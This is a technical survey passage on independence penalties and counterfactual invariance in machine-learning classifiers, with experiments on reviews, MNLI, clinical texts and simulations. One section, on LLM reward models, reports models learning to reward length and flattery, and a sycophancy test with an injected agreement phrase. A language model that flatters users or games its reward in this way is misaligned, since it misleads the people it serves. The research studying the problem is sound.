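Quinzan and colleagues suggest training without the penalty, deciding how much accuracy to give up, such as 5%, and then searching for the largest γ that stays within this limit. Makar and colleagues instead compute the MMD on held-out parts of the data, discard every model whose MMD differs significantly from zero, and choose the most accurate of the rest. They use held-out data because a model can overfit the penalty, which makes its MMD look smaller on the training examples than it really is.

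The first rule can exclude the model we want. In the earlier example where a spurious feature was right 90% of the time in training, the best invariant classifier was right 75% of the time. A developer who would accept a loss of at most 5 points could never select it. The second rule also has a weakness: with little held-out data, the test may miss a real dependence. If there is enough data, the second rule seems the better starting point for robustness to a large shift.

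### What developers have to supply

All these methods need a record of Z for the training examples. The finished classifier doesn't need it, so a hospital could use patients' sex to compute the penalty and then deploy a model that takes only the X-ray as input.

Sometimes only a proxy is available, such as star ratings for sentiment. Suppose the proxy is wrong at random in 20% of cases, and positive and negative sentiment are equally common. If a classifier's average predictions are 62% and 38% when reviews are grouped by true sentiment, they become 57.2% and 42.8% when reviews are grouped by the proxy. The gap shrinks from 24 points to 14.4, but it is zero for the proxy exactly when it is zero for sentiment. Random errors therefore weaken the penalty without changing its target. Systematic errors are worse because a classifier could satisfy the signature for the proxy and still respond to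 sentiment, for example if sarcastic reviews always get the wrong proxy value.

Developers also need the right causal graph, which they usually can't learn from the data alone. Kaur and colleagues show that developers can use data to determine whether Z is associated with the label and, in some special cases with several environments, why. In general, though, someone has to specify whether the association comes from confounding, selection or an effect of the label on Z. Quinzan and colleagues call the need for a known graph a key limitation of all work in this area, because one can nearly always think of a plausible common cause that the graph leaves out.

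Some disagreements about the causal graph don't change which penalty to use. Veitch and colleagues and Mouli and colleagues disagree over whether the text of a review causes its helpfulness. If a confounder links sentiment to helpfulness, and nothing links sentiment to the content, both graphs call for the marginal penalty because helpfulness (Y) is a collider in each. It matters more whether the site dropped some reviews before anyone built the dataset, because selection that depends on both sentiment and helpfulness would make that penalty wrong in either graph.

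## Do the penalties make models more robust in experiments?

The independence penalties worked well in the experiments that introduced them, but a larger comparison in 2026 found that they added almost nothing to ordinary training. The results are hard to interpret partly because the experiments measure different things. Some measure whether predictions stay the same when Z changes, often using the *flip rate*, the share of inputs whose predicted label changes. Others measure whether a model stays accurate when the association between Z and the label changes.

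### A cue with known counterfactuals

In 2021 Veitch and colleagues tested their penalties by fine-tuning BERT on the Amazon reviews described earlier. They first added an artificial spurious cue to the reviews so that they would have known counterfactuals for comparison. For each review, they set Z to 0 or 1 at random and altered the words "the" and "a" to match, for example by writing "thexxxxx" when Z was 1. The label was the review's star rating, and they selected reviews so that the label agreed with Z in 30% of cases. These data are anti-causal because the reviewer's rating shapes the text, so the conditional penalty is the appropriate one.

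Undoing the alteration gives the exact counterfactual of each review. With the conditional penalty, the best model changed its predicted label for 1.4% of the reviews (its flip rate) and lost little accuracy on ordinary test reviews. With the marginal penalty, the best flip rate was 2.8%, and penalties strong enough to lower the flip rate much also made the model very inaccurate. A low flip rate means little if the model is inaccurate, because a model that gives every review the same label has a flip rate of zero.

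This is fairly direct evidence that a penalty on whole distributions can make individual predictions invariant. But the cue was unusually easy to ignore, because it appeared in a few recognisable words that otherwise contain almost no information about the rating. Sentiment, by contrast, is spread through a whole review and mixed with its content.

### Swapped adjectives in real reviews

Veitch and colleagues therefore ran a second test with sentiment as Z, measured by whether the star rating was low or high. One task, predicting helpfulness, runs in the causal direction. The other, predicting whether the product had the category tag "Clothing" (boots typically don't), is anti-causal, because the type of product affects what people write about it. To approximate counterfactuals, they replaced positive adjectives with random negative ones and vice versa.

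In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal structure made predictions less sensitive to the swaps. On the anti-causal data, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than ordinary training did. This fits the earlier point that a classifier may have to detect Z to satisfy the wrong signature.

The mismatched penalty's failure also serves as a control. The two penalties differ only in which reviews they compare. They have the same mathematical form, and Veitch and colleagues applied them to the same model with the same range of weights. If the benefit came from regularization alone, the mismatched penalty should have helped too.

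The swaps are a rather crude way to change sentiment. Replacing "lovely" with "horrible" in "These lovely boots fell apart in a week" leaves the complaint in place, so a model can pass this test by ignoring adjectives while still picking up sentiment from the rest of the text.

### Accuracy as the association changes

Veitch and colleagues varied the association between sentiment and helpfulness step by step across a series of Amazon test sets, including the one on which ordinary classifiers did worse than chance. The unpenalised model's accuracy fell steeply as the association moved away from its training level. Models with a small MMD of the matching kind stayed more accurate, but they were somewhat less accurate on the training distribution, as expected of models that don't use sentiment.

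Veitch and colleagues set the strength of the association by making the number of votes that counted as "helpful" depend on the star rating. This let them control the association precisely while keeping the labels balanced. A natural shift would probably change other things as well.

Their last experiment used an association that was already in the data. In MNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs described earlier, a pair is much more likely to have the label "contradiction" if its second sentence contains a negation word such as "not". Annotators wrote the sentences to fit a given label, so the task is anti-causal. Veitch and colleagues split the pairs into six groups, based on which of the three labels they had and whether they contained a negation word. They then measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model did worst. If a shift changes only the sizes of the groups,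 overall accuracy can't fall below this value.

The conditional penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy and only slightly reduced overall accuracy, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the model gave every pair the same label, so it was wrong about every pair with a different true label and its worst-group accuracy was zero.

But worst-group accuracy can also improve because the conditional penalty gives rare combinations of label and negation more influence than ordinary training does, much as reweighting the data would. The penalty compares the distributions of whole groups, so a rare group can matter as much as a common one. A comparison with ordinary training on rebalanced data is needed to measure how much the penalty contributes beyond this reweighting effect.

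### Penalties against rebalanced data

Tan and colleagues made that comparison in 2026, testing ordinary training and 17 alternatives on three text datasets in which Z is the source of the text. The tasks were detecting drug abuse in clinical notes, predicting patients' deaths from hospital records, and detecting hate speech. In the training data, about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% of those from the other had the positive label. The main test reversed these percentages and kept the overall frequencies of labels and sources the same, as the theory of causally compatible distributions requires.

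The table shows worst-group accuracy after the shift for ordinary training, two methods that enforce independence, and two that rebalance the data. The adversarial method, described earlier as an alternative to the MMD, takes the label into account here.

| Training method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 83% | 37% | 51% | 57% |
| MMD penalty | 85% | 38% | 51% | 58% |
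| Conditional adversarial training | 87% | 37% | 45% | 56% |
| Upsampling (repeating rare combinations) | 87% | 47% | 58% | 64% |
| Downsampling (discarding common combinations) | 87% | 47% | 61% | 65% |

The MMD penalty's gains were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Discarding data until the label and source were independent worked better, and the two next-best methods also use balanced sampling. Tan and colleagues found similar results when Z was a patient's sex, the race mentioned in an online comment, or the genre of a text.

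One possible reason the penalty helped so little here, after helping so much in 2021, is that the standard MMD method compares sources without regard to the label, whereas Tan and colleagues' analysis requires independence *given* the label. But the conditional adversarial method enforces that kind of independence and did no better, so this mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

How each team chose its settings may also matter. Veitch and colleagues plotted results for every penalty strength, so their graphs show what the best strengths can achieve. Tan and colleagues tried 16 random settings per method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, without using the shifted test data, which is closer to what a developer could do. But they also found that, with ordinary training, worst-group accuracy before the shift was a poor guide to worst-group accuracy after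 it, so their rule may have missed settings that would have helped.

They also report that the sources remained visibly separated in the models' representations, and that methods such as MMD could not easily remove the gap. If so, the penalised models never came close to invariance, and their poor results are stronger evidence against the training method than against invariance as a goal. Rebalancing has a similar goal, but it works by making the source no longer useful for prediction during training. When Z is binary and every combination has enough examples, rebalancing looks like the better method to try first.

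Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, encountered similar problems with image classifiers. They compared five ways of correcting a classifier that relies on a spurious feature, none of which is an independence penalty. Their datasets were small and had very strong spurious associations. One of the methods, Group DRO, prioritizes the group with the worst loss, and another retrains the last layer on a small balanced dataset. The method that performed most consistently, which Bender had helped develop, trains on generated counterfactual images.

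Two of Delzer and Bender's findings also matter for independence penalties, which need a record of Z and a well-chosen weight. The validation data contained so few examples of the rare combinations that choosing settings became unreliable. Most of the methods also need to know which examples contain the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender tried to recover this information with an automated tool, but it worked poorly when the features were complex or the groups very unequal.

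### How invariant do the models become?

The penalised models in Tan and colleagues' study may not have been invariant. Quinzan and colleagues examined when a penalty does produce invariance by measuring it directly in simulations of 10,000 cases each. For each case, they computed the prediction under many different values of Z and took the variance of those predictions, then averaged the variances over all cases. If changing Z moves a prediction between 0.4 and 0.6, with both equally likely, the variance is 0.01. An invariant predictor has a variance of zero. The calculation requires the full causal model, so it works only for simulated data.

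They compared their HSCIC penalty with two methods that Kusner and colleagues proposed for counterfactual fairness. The simpler one uses only the inputs that Z does not affect. The other also uses *residuals*, which are the affected inputs minus their values predicted from Z. The table gives results for two simulated datasets, with all figures in thousandths. "Error" is the mean squared error.

| Predictor | Error, dataset 1 | Variance, dataset 1 | Error, dataset 2 | Variance, dataset 2 |
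|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest penalty tested | 0.012 | 55 | 0.0006 | 56 |
| Strongest penalty tested | 3.5 | 49 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Unaffected inputs only | 10.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Unaffected inputs and residuals | 2.7 | 60 | 4.0 | 26 |

On dataset 2, the penalty reduced the variance by a factor of 40, and the error stayed well below that of either alternative. On dataset 1, it reduced the variance by only about a tenth, which is less than the standard deviation between runs, and the error grew almost 300-fold. A stronger penalty might have reduced the variance further while increasing the error even more. In dataset 1, Z is a term in the equation for the outcome, so no predictor could become invariant without losing accuracy.

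In another simulation, Quinzan and colleagues tested a predictor that left Z out of its inputs. Its variance was 9.0 thousandths and its error was 3.0. The penalised predictor did better on both, with a variance of 0.35 thousandths and an error of 2.5. Leaving out Z is not enough because the other inputs still contain information about it.

Quinzan and colleagues also compared their penalty with the one that Veitch and colleagues recommend for each causal structure, and the two performed about equally well. In the causal-direction simulation, for example, both produced a variance of 0.19 at one penalty strength and 0.18 at twice that strength. The simulations included a hidden confounder, which violates the assumptions behind Quinzan and colleagues' guarantee, so their penalty was only a heuristic here.

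For real data, they used a well-known collection of census records to predict whether a person's income exceeded a threshold, with predictions meant to be invariant to gender and age. The true counterfactuals are unknown, so they estimated them with a neural network based on an assumed causal graph, and any mistakes in that model carry over to the results. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. When the estimated variance was close to zero, the penalised predictor was about as accurate as one that used only the inputs unaffected by gender and age. This is expected because enforcing their criterion exactly can amount to dropping the affected inputs.

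Other researchers who tested the HSCIC penalty had mixed results. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (2022), which introduced a rival penalty called CIRCE, found a similar trade-off between error and invariance for the two methods when Z had many dimensions. In a further test, HSCIC became less effective as the number of dimensions grew and failed completely at 20. Quinzan and colleagues had reported good results with up to 100 dimensions, but only Z had more than one dimension in their simulations, which may explain the disagreement.

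*DISCO* (2025) compared HSCIC and CIRCE with its own method on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes whose position, size and orientation are known. All three methods made the predictions similarly insensitive to the spurious variable, but HSCIC and CIRCE also removed information about the target. Across the generated counterfactual images, the HSCIC model's predictions explained about 60% of the variation in the target, and the new method's predictions explained more.

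In all their experiments, Quinzan and colleagues measure error on data from the training distribution. They show that a penalty can make a model more invariant at some loss of accuracy, but not that the model does better after a shift.

### Reward models for language models

Researchers have also applied independence penalties to reward models, whose scores guide the training of large language models. A reward model learns from pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. If people tended to prefer longer or more flattering responses, the model may learn to reward length or flattery.

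*Beyond Reward Hacking* adds MMD penalties to reward models based on Llama-3 8B, a small language model by current standards, and then uses those reward models to train the same language model. It tests a marginal penalty, which compares all responses, and a conditional penalty, which compares preferred and rejected responses separately.

To test for sycophancy, the team created a spurious cue by adding the phrase "Yes, you are right." to preferred responses with 80% probability and to rejected ones with 20% probability. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 93% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 63% with the marginal penalty and 20% with the conditional penalty.

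The team's causal diagram implies the marginal penalty, but the conditional one did much better. This can be explained by how they built the data. The probability of adding the phrase to a response depended on whether people preferred that response, so the label affected Z. Preferred responses have better content on average and contain the phrase more often, so a reward model that judges only content will still give higher average scores to responses with the phrase. Among preferred responses alone, or rejected ones alone, content and phrase are unrelated. The conditional signature is therefore the correct one for this dataset.

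The experiment tests something different from what people usually call sycophancy. In the team's prompts, the user suggests the *correct* answer and expresses doubt, so the model was right to agree. The test shows that the penalty can break a verbal habit, but not that it stops a model from endorsing false claims.

**Length.** As the team strengthened the penalty, the reward model's top-ranked responses became shorter. This shows that its preference for length weakened, but not that it became invariant to length, because a model that overcorrected and preferred short responses would produce the same trend. Language models trained with either penalty also won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a simple deduction for length.

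**Demographic bias.** The team estimated how strongly a person's age, race and gender affected the answers to questions about hypothetical decisions, such as whether a patient should get priority for a kidney transplant. The average effect fell from 0.121 with the ordinary reward model to 0.084 with the conditional penalty and 0.058 with the marginal one. But in the scenarios that test for implicit bias, the conditional penalty increased the effect of gender from 0.181 to 0.264. In GPT-4's comparisons of responses to general requests, the penalties made little difference to quality.

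**Concepts in reviews.** The team trained the language model to classify reviews as positive or negative, using data in which every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. They then measured how far mentioning the concept pushed predictions towards "positive" or "negative", with zero meaning no bias. The table shows some of the results.

| Reviews and concept | Measure | Ordinary reward model | Marginal penalty | Conditional penalty |
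|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, food | Bias | 7.3 | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| Yelp, food | Accuracy when mentioned | 67% | 98% | 99% |
| IMDB, comedy | Bias | 20.1 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| IMDB, comedy | Accuracy when mentioned | 76% | 89% | 56% |
| Amazon, style | Bias | −10.2 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| Amazon, style | Accuracy when mentioned | 74% | 72% | 81% |

Both penalties reduced the bias in all three cases, but accuracy did not follow the same pattern. On the Yelp reviews, the ordinary model misclassified a third of the reviews that mentioned food, although its measured bias was only about 7 points. It seems unlikely that removing such a small bias could by itself raise accuracy to almost 100%, so the penalties may also have made training more stable or kept the reward model from overfitting. On the IMDB film reviews, the conditional penalty reduced the bias most but left the classifier only slightly more accurate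 than chance.

Reward models can also improve without an independence penalty. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) uses a training objective that favours responses that fit the prompt, and measures fit by predicting the prompt from the response. This improved a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by 3.6%. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) teaches invariance with generated pairs of responses instead of a penalty.

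We can't tell from a higher accuracy score whether a reward model has become invariant. A more informative experiment would compare an independence penalty with an ordinary regulariser, such as weight decay, that reduces accuracy on the training distribution by the same amount. If only the independence penalty reduced the flip rate and preserved accuracy after a shift, we could be more confident that invariance was responsible.

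## Does passing an independence test show that a model is invariant?

Passing an independence test does not show that a model is invariant. An invariant predictor must satisfy its independence signature, but a predictor can satisfy the signature perfectly and still change its output in every case when Z changes. Fawkes and Evans base the main theoretical objection to independence penalties on this gap. They prove that independences alone do not limit how often the output changes. They also prove that in almost all discrete models, a predictor that uses anything Z affects can't be exactly invariant unless it is constant.

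### One dataset, many causal models

The central example has two variables, Z and Y, each 0 or 1. Z may affect Y, and nothing else connects them. We can think of Y as a classifier's output. In any single case the noise is fixed, so Y can respond to Z in only four ways: it is always 0, always 1, equal to Z, or the opposite of Z. A causal model for Y therefore only specifies how common each of these four kinds of case is.

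Suppose that in the data Y is 0 half the time for each value of Z, so Y and Z are independent. A model fits these data if Y is always 0 in a share λ of cases, always 1 in another λ, equal to Z in 0.5 − λ, and equal to 1 − Z in the remaining 0.5 − λ, where λ is any number from 0 to 0.5. Changing Z leaves Y the same only in the first two groups, so P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = 2λ.

| λ | Always 0 | Always 1 | Copies Z | Opposite of Z | P(Y(0) = Y(1)) |
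|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 1 |

All four models produce the same data because the copying and opposite cases cancel out. They would also produce the same results in an experiment that set Z at random. The model with λ = 0 is the earlier bank example, where every applicant would have received the opposite decision in the other group.

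An even split between the two outputs is the worst case. If Y is 0 with probability p for both values of Z, then P(Y(0) = Y(1)) = 1 − 2p + 2λ, where λ = P(Y(0) = Y(1) = 0) lies between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. With p = 0.95, P(Y(0) = Y(1)) is at least 0.9. So if a classifier flags 5% of cases whatever the value of Z, changing Z can change its output in at most 10% of cases. This limit comes from the low flag rate, which the independence test doesn't measure.

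A classifier's accuracy also limits how often its output can change when Z changes. Suppose the data are anti-causal, cases with the same label are comparable across values of Z, and a classifier is right 80% of the time for every combination of Z and a binary label. It is then wrong on 20% of the inputs X(0) and 20% of the inputs X(1). Changing Z does not change the true label, so whenever the output changes, one of the two outputs is wrong. The flip rate is therefore at most 40%, but any value from 0 to 40% is consistent with the data. For a classifier that is right 99% of the time in every combination, the limit is 2%.

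### What the propositions establish

Proposition 4.4 of Fawkes and Evans generalises the example by showing that no set of independences implies any bound on P(Y(z) = Y(z')), even when Y is binary. Testing more variables doesn't help, because we can extend the example with any number of variables unrelated to Z or Y. The model then satisfies every independence we might test, and P(Y(0) = Y(1)) can still be anything from 0 to 1.

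Proposition 4.5 carries this over to functions. No independences imply that a non-constant f is invariant, and if f has two possible outputs, none imply a bound on P(f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))). The earlier model X = C + Z, with C equal to 0 or 2, and its rival, in which X = 3 − C when Z = 1, show how this can happen when we know exactly what the classifier does. The rule "predict 2 if x is at least 2" predicts 2 for half of the cases at each value of Z in both models, but changing Z never changes its output in the first and always does in the second. We know the rule's output for every input, but not which inputs belong to the same case. (If C is the label, then labelled data do distinguish these two models, because the rule is always wrong in the second one when Z = 1.)

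Proposition 4.4 also states that among the discrete models that satisfy the independences, the invariant ones have *Lebesgue measure zero*. Lebesgue measure generalises length and volume. In the example, λ ranges from 0 to 0.5 and only λ = 0.5 gives invariance, and a single point has zero length. The proof uses the fact that P(Y(z) = Y(z')) is a ratio of polynomials in the model's parameters, so it equals 1 either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. The bank example shows that it does not equal 1 everywhere.

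Invariance can still be likely in practice, because many variables have no effect on each other, and λ is exactly 0.5 if Z has no effect on Y. Fawkes and Evans compare their result with *faithfulness*, a common assumption in research on learning causal graphs from data. It holds that independences in the data come from the structure of the graph and not from effects that happen to cancel. The usual defence is that exact cancellation also has measure zero. In the binary example, faithfulness would favour invariance, because the simplest explanation of the independence is that Z does not affect Y.

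That defence is much weaker for a classifier trained with an independence penalty. In nature, two effects of Z would cancel only by coincidence, but the penalty falls whenever two effects of Z on the output cancel, so training can produce the cancellation. A low penalty is therefore weaker evidence of invariance than the same independence would be in a classifier trained without the penalty.

### When only constants are left

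In almost all discrete causal models, a function is invariant exactly when it depends only on variables that Z does not affect (Proposition 4.6). If Z affects every input variable, the only invariant functions are constants, which carry no information about the input.

Adding a little noise to the C + Z model shows why. Let X = C + Z + N, where C is 0 or 2 with equal probability and Z is 0 or 1. The noise N is 1 in 1% of cases and 0 otherwise, independently of C.

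| C | N | Share of cases | X if Z = 0 | X if Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 49.5% | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 49.5% | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5% | 3 | 4 |

Without the noise, the inputs fell into two classes, {0, 1} and {2, 3}. The case with C = 0 and N = 1 now links 1 to 2, which merges the classes, and the last row adds 4 to the merged class. An invariant function must give all five inputs the same output, so it can't do better than guessing C.

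Yet the output of the rule "predict 2 if x is at least 2" changes with Z only when C = 0 and N = 1, so its flip rate is 0.5%. The rule is wrong only when C = 0, N = 1 and Z = 1, so it recovers C at least 99.5% of the time.

An independence test would still reject this rule, given enough data. When C = 0, the rule never predicts 2 if Z = 0, but it predicts 2 in 1% of cases if Z = 1. The bank's decisions, however, would pass a test of independence from Z on any amount of data. So the test can reject a predictor that is almost invariant and pass one that is as far from invariant as possible.

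The result holds for almost all discrete models because a typical one gives every possible response to Z a positive probability, and a function is not invariant if its output changes with any positive probability, however small. For any function that uses an affected variable, Fawkes and Evans construct a model in which changing Z changes the function's output. By the same polynomial argument as before, the models in which that function is invariant have measure zero. There are finitely many such functions, so the models in which at least one of them is invariant also have measure zero.

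Developers who predict from tabular data can drop the columns that Z affects, but a review has no columns to drop.

### Models that are not discrete

The measure-zero results cover only discrete models, and Fawkes and Evans leave open which other models allow useful invariant functions. Linear models often do. Suppose a lamp of brightness Z adds b₁Z to one pixel and b₂Z to another:

X₁ = C₁ + b₁Z

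X₂ = C₂ + b₂Z

The combination b₂X₁ − b₁X₂ equals b₂C₁ − b₁C₂, which does not depend on Z. Such a combination exists for any b₁ and b₂, so useful invariant functions are typical here. This is because the lamp affects every photograph in the same way in a linear model, whereas a general discrete model allows it to affect each one differently. Digital images and texts are discrete, so Proposition 4.6 is relevant to them, but how much it matters depends on whether Z can realistically affect each case in an arbitrary way.

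Continuous models can also lack a bound. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, gave a counterexample to this claim using normal distributions.

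We can think of it as an exam taken by people from two groups, where group membership is as good as random. The predictor standardises each score within its group, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The result has the same distribution in both groups, so it is independent of group. But the data say nothing about ρ, the correlation between the score a person would get in one group and the score the same person would get in the other. For someone two standard deviations above average in group 0, the standardised score in group 1 would be

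- exactly 2 if ρ = 1,
- 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.87, if ρ = 0.5,
- 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, if ρ = 0.

The predictor is invariant only if ρ = 1.

Silva agrees that independence can imply invariance under strong causal assumptions. If X = Z + ε, with the same noise ε whatever the value of Z, then X − Z equals ε. When Z and ε are normally distributed, any linear predictor based on X and Z that is independent of Z must be a function of ε, so it is invariant. However, if each value of Z had its own noise term, the data could look the same, even in an experiment, and the conclusion would fail. The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that the noise is shared, which no independence test can check.

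### Balanced words that still matter

Similar confusion arises over what makes a feature spurious. In 2021 Gardner and colleagues proposed that in language tasks every correlation between a single input feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious. A good dataset would then make each word uninformative about the label on its own. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a small grammar to show that this condition neither implies nor is implied by counterfactual invariance, meaning that the true label stays the same when the word is changed. Whether a classifier should ignore the word depends on this invariance.

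The grammar produces sentences such as "the pizza was delicious", made up of a food, a verb phrase and an adjective. Pizza with positive sentiment and sushi with negative sentiment each have probability (1 + α)/4, and the other two combinations each have probability (1 − α)/4. If α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, compared with 20% of those about sushi. The food helps predict sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. A classifier should ignore this correlation, because α could easily have the opposite sign on another site.

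Negation is an example of the reverse. Suppose that "was great", "wasn't disappointing", "was disappointing" and "wasn't great" are equally common. Half of the sentences with "wasn't" and half of those with "great" are positive, so neither word predicts sentiment on its own. But adding or removing the negation always reverses the sentiment, as does swapping the adjective. The effects cancel, as in the binary example.

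This balance is fragile. If fewer than half of positive sentences and fewer than half of negative sentences use negation, "great" becomes a sign of positive sentiment, as it is in ordinary English. Eisenstein argues that larger grammars need more such balances, so datasets in which every word is uninformative will be extremely rare. Developers should instead look for words that are informative even though the label is invariant to them, which requires knowledge of the task.

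Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, similarly distinguish *irrelevant* features, such as a director's name in a film review, from *necessary* ones, such as negation. "The differential will not grow" contradicts the statement that the differential compounds over time, but without seeing the word "not" we can't tell whether it does. A model that ignored negation would therefore be wrong about many sentence pairs. So although the conditional penalty helped in Veitch and colleagues' MNLI experiment, full invariance to negation would have been the wrong goal there.

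Necessary features also need a different kind of test, because deleting a word like "not" should change the prediction. Testers can keep the feature and vary the rest of the text, but the result then depends on what they vary. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where the first does not imply the second. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI and 56.2% of those from HANS, a test set with more difficult grammar.

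### What a test can certify

Veitch and colleagues accept that the signature is not sufficient for invariance, and they point to the low flip rates they measured after training. Those measurements are the right kind of evidence because they compare individual cases, and they are most convincing for the artificial cue, which has exact counterfactuals.

Quinzan and colleagues also accept Proposition 4.4, and note that enforcing a consequence of invariance need not improve invariance itself. They therefore require only equal distributions. Fawkes and Evans show that if W is a valid adjustment set, independence from Z given W is equivalent to distributional invariance within the groups that W defines. But if W includes a variable through which Z affects the output, the negative results apply again unless one adds assumptions such as the injectivity condition described earlier.

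Equal distributions may be enough for robustness, because Makar and D'Amour's proof of stable risk for anti-causal data requires only independence given the label. The classifier that is right 80% of the time in every combination keeps that accuracy whether its flip rate is 0 or 40%. The flip rate matters more when individual decisions are important, as they are for a loan applicant.

When real counterfactuals are unavailable, a generative model can produce substitutes. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (Ma, Quinzan and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test classifiers that have already been trained. Its system encodes an X-ray, removes information about a sensitive attribute such as sex from the encoding, and generates a new image with a different value of that attribute. A statistical test then compares the classifier's predictions for the two images. On synthetic data, the method flagged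 96.1% of biased models and 22.0% of fair ones. If 10 of 100 models were biased, it would flag about 10 biased models and 20 fair ones, so a flagged model needs further checking.

The method also relies on an independence condition, because it removes the attribute by minimising the statistical dependence between the code and the attribute. Independence does not determine which images belong to the same patient, so Ma and colleagues have to assume that the code keeps everything else about the patient fixed. The paired t-test they use for yes-or-no predictions only checks whether the average change is zero. A classifier that changed the same number of predictions in each direction would pass, so testers should also count the changed predictions.

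### Choosing a tolerance

If exact invariance leaves only constants, developers must decide how large a flip rate they can accept. In anti-causal data, among cases with a given label, the error rates at Z = 0 and Z = 1 can't differ by more than the share of cases whose output changes when Z is flipped. A shift in the association between Z and the label only changes how much weight each error rate gets, so accuracy can't move by more than the flip rate. In the noisy C + Z example, accuracy stays between 99.5% and 100%. A developer who can tolerate losing two points of accuracy could therefore accept a flip rate of 2%, provided that the counterfactuals used to measure it are right.

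Exact invariance holds for every kind of case, so it still holds when some kinds become more or less common. A tolerance on the flip rate doesn't guarantee this, because the flip rate is an average over one population and can hide a small group in which every output changes, like the cases with C = 0 and N = 1. If N = 1 became as common as N = 0, the rule's flip rate would rise from 0.5% to 25%. For a review classifier, the small group might be sarcastic writers, so it makes sense to measure their flip rate separately before using the classifier on a site where sarcasm is common.

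## Can generated counterfactual examples teach the invariance?

Unlike an independence penalty, which compares groups of predictions, *counterfactual data augmentation* uses the fact that two inputs are versions of the same case. For each training example, developers add altered versions that show other values of Z and have the same label. For a helpful review that begins "Great shoes!", they add a copy that begins "Bad shoes!" and is also labeled "helpful". If the added versions are correct and complete, a classifier that labels them all correctly is counterfactually invariant, because every version of a case has the same label. In practice, the versions come from annotators, image generators and language models, and they are rarely all correct or complete.

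### What complete counterfactuals achieve

Suppose Z has K possible values. Training on N examples and all their versions minimises

(1/NK) Σ_i Σ_z loss(f(x_i(z)), y_i)

where x_i(z) is example i with Z set to z.

The added versions remove the association between Z and the label. In 1,000 reviews with the association that Veitch and colleagues built into their Amazon data, 150 of the 500 positive reviews are helpful, as are 350 of the 500 negative ones. Adding the opposite-sentiment version of each review gives 1,000 positive reviews, of which 150 + 350 = 500 are helpful, and the same numbers for negative reviews, so sentiment no longer predicts helpfulness.

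Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, show that when the counterfactuals are exact, the expected loss equals the loss on a distribution where Z is independent of the label. When the data are anti-causal and the association is purely spurious, the best classifier for that distribution is the minimax predictor described earlier.

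Removing the association doesn't always produce invariance, though. In the earlier model X = C + Z, with C and Z both 0 or 1 and C as the label, training on the complete set still favours a predictor that identifies C correctly when X is 0 or 2 over the invariant one, which does no better than guessing. Developers who want invariance even when it lowers accuracy need an extra term in the loss that penalises any difference between f(x_i(z)) and f(x_i(z')).

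### Edits by people

In 2019 Divyansh Kaushik, Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton had annotators make small changes to texts so that the correct *label* changed. According to *PairCFR* (2024), which trains on the resulting data, they include 2,440 film reviews with one revised version each, and 2,266 sentence pairs with four revised versions each. The pairs come from SNLI, a collection similar to MNLI, and have four versions because annotators could change either sentence to reach either of the two other labels.

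These edits change the label and leave Z unchanged, whereas turning "Great shoes!" into "Bad shoes!" does the reverse. They can still break a spurious association. If every horror film review is paired with a version that gives the opposite verdict, the word "horror" occurs equally often with both labels.

However, annotators also leave real evidence unchanged. Suppose someone turns "Dreadful acting, and I checked my watch twice" into a positive review by changing only "dreadful" to "wonderful". Checking one's watch now occurs with both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore a sign of boredom. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, attribute the limited benefit of such data to a lack of diversity in the edits.

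*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares the edited SNLI data with ordinary SNLI data of similar size. Models trained on the edited data generalised no better and could be less robust on difficult test examples. The comparison is fair for deciding how to use annotators' time, but it doesn't measure how well edits to Z would work.

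### Image generators

Image generators can change Z without an annotator. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, built one that produces an object's shape, its texture and the background separately, then combines them:

image = mask × texture + (1 − mask) × background

The mask is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Each part can come from a different class, so the network can generate an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry.

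One test of the method used handwritten digits whose colour indicated the digit in training but was random at test. Ordinary training reached 35.9% test accuracy. Adding generated images that recombined digits and colours raised this to 95.1%, while adding generated images that kept the usual combinations raised it only to 40.7%, so the recombination mattered much more than the extra data.

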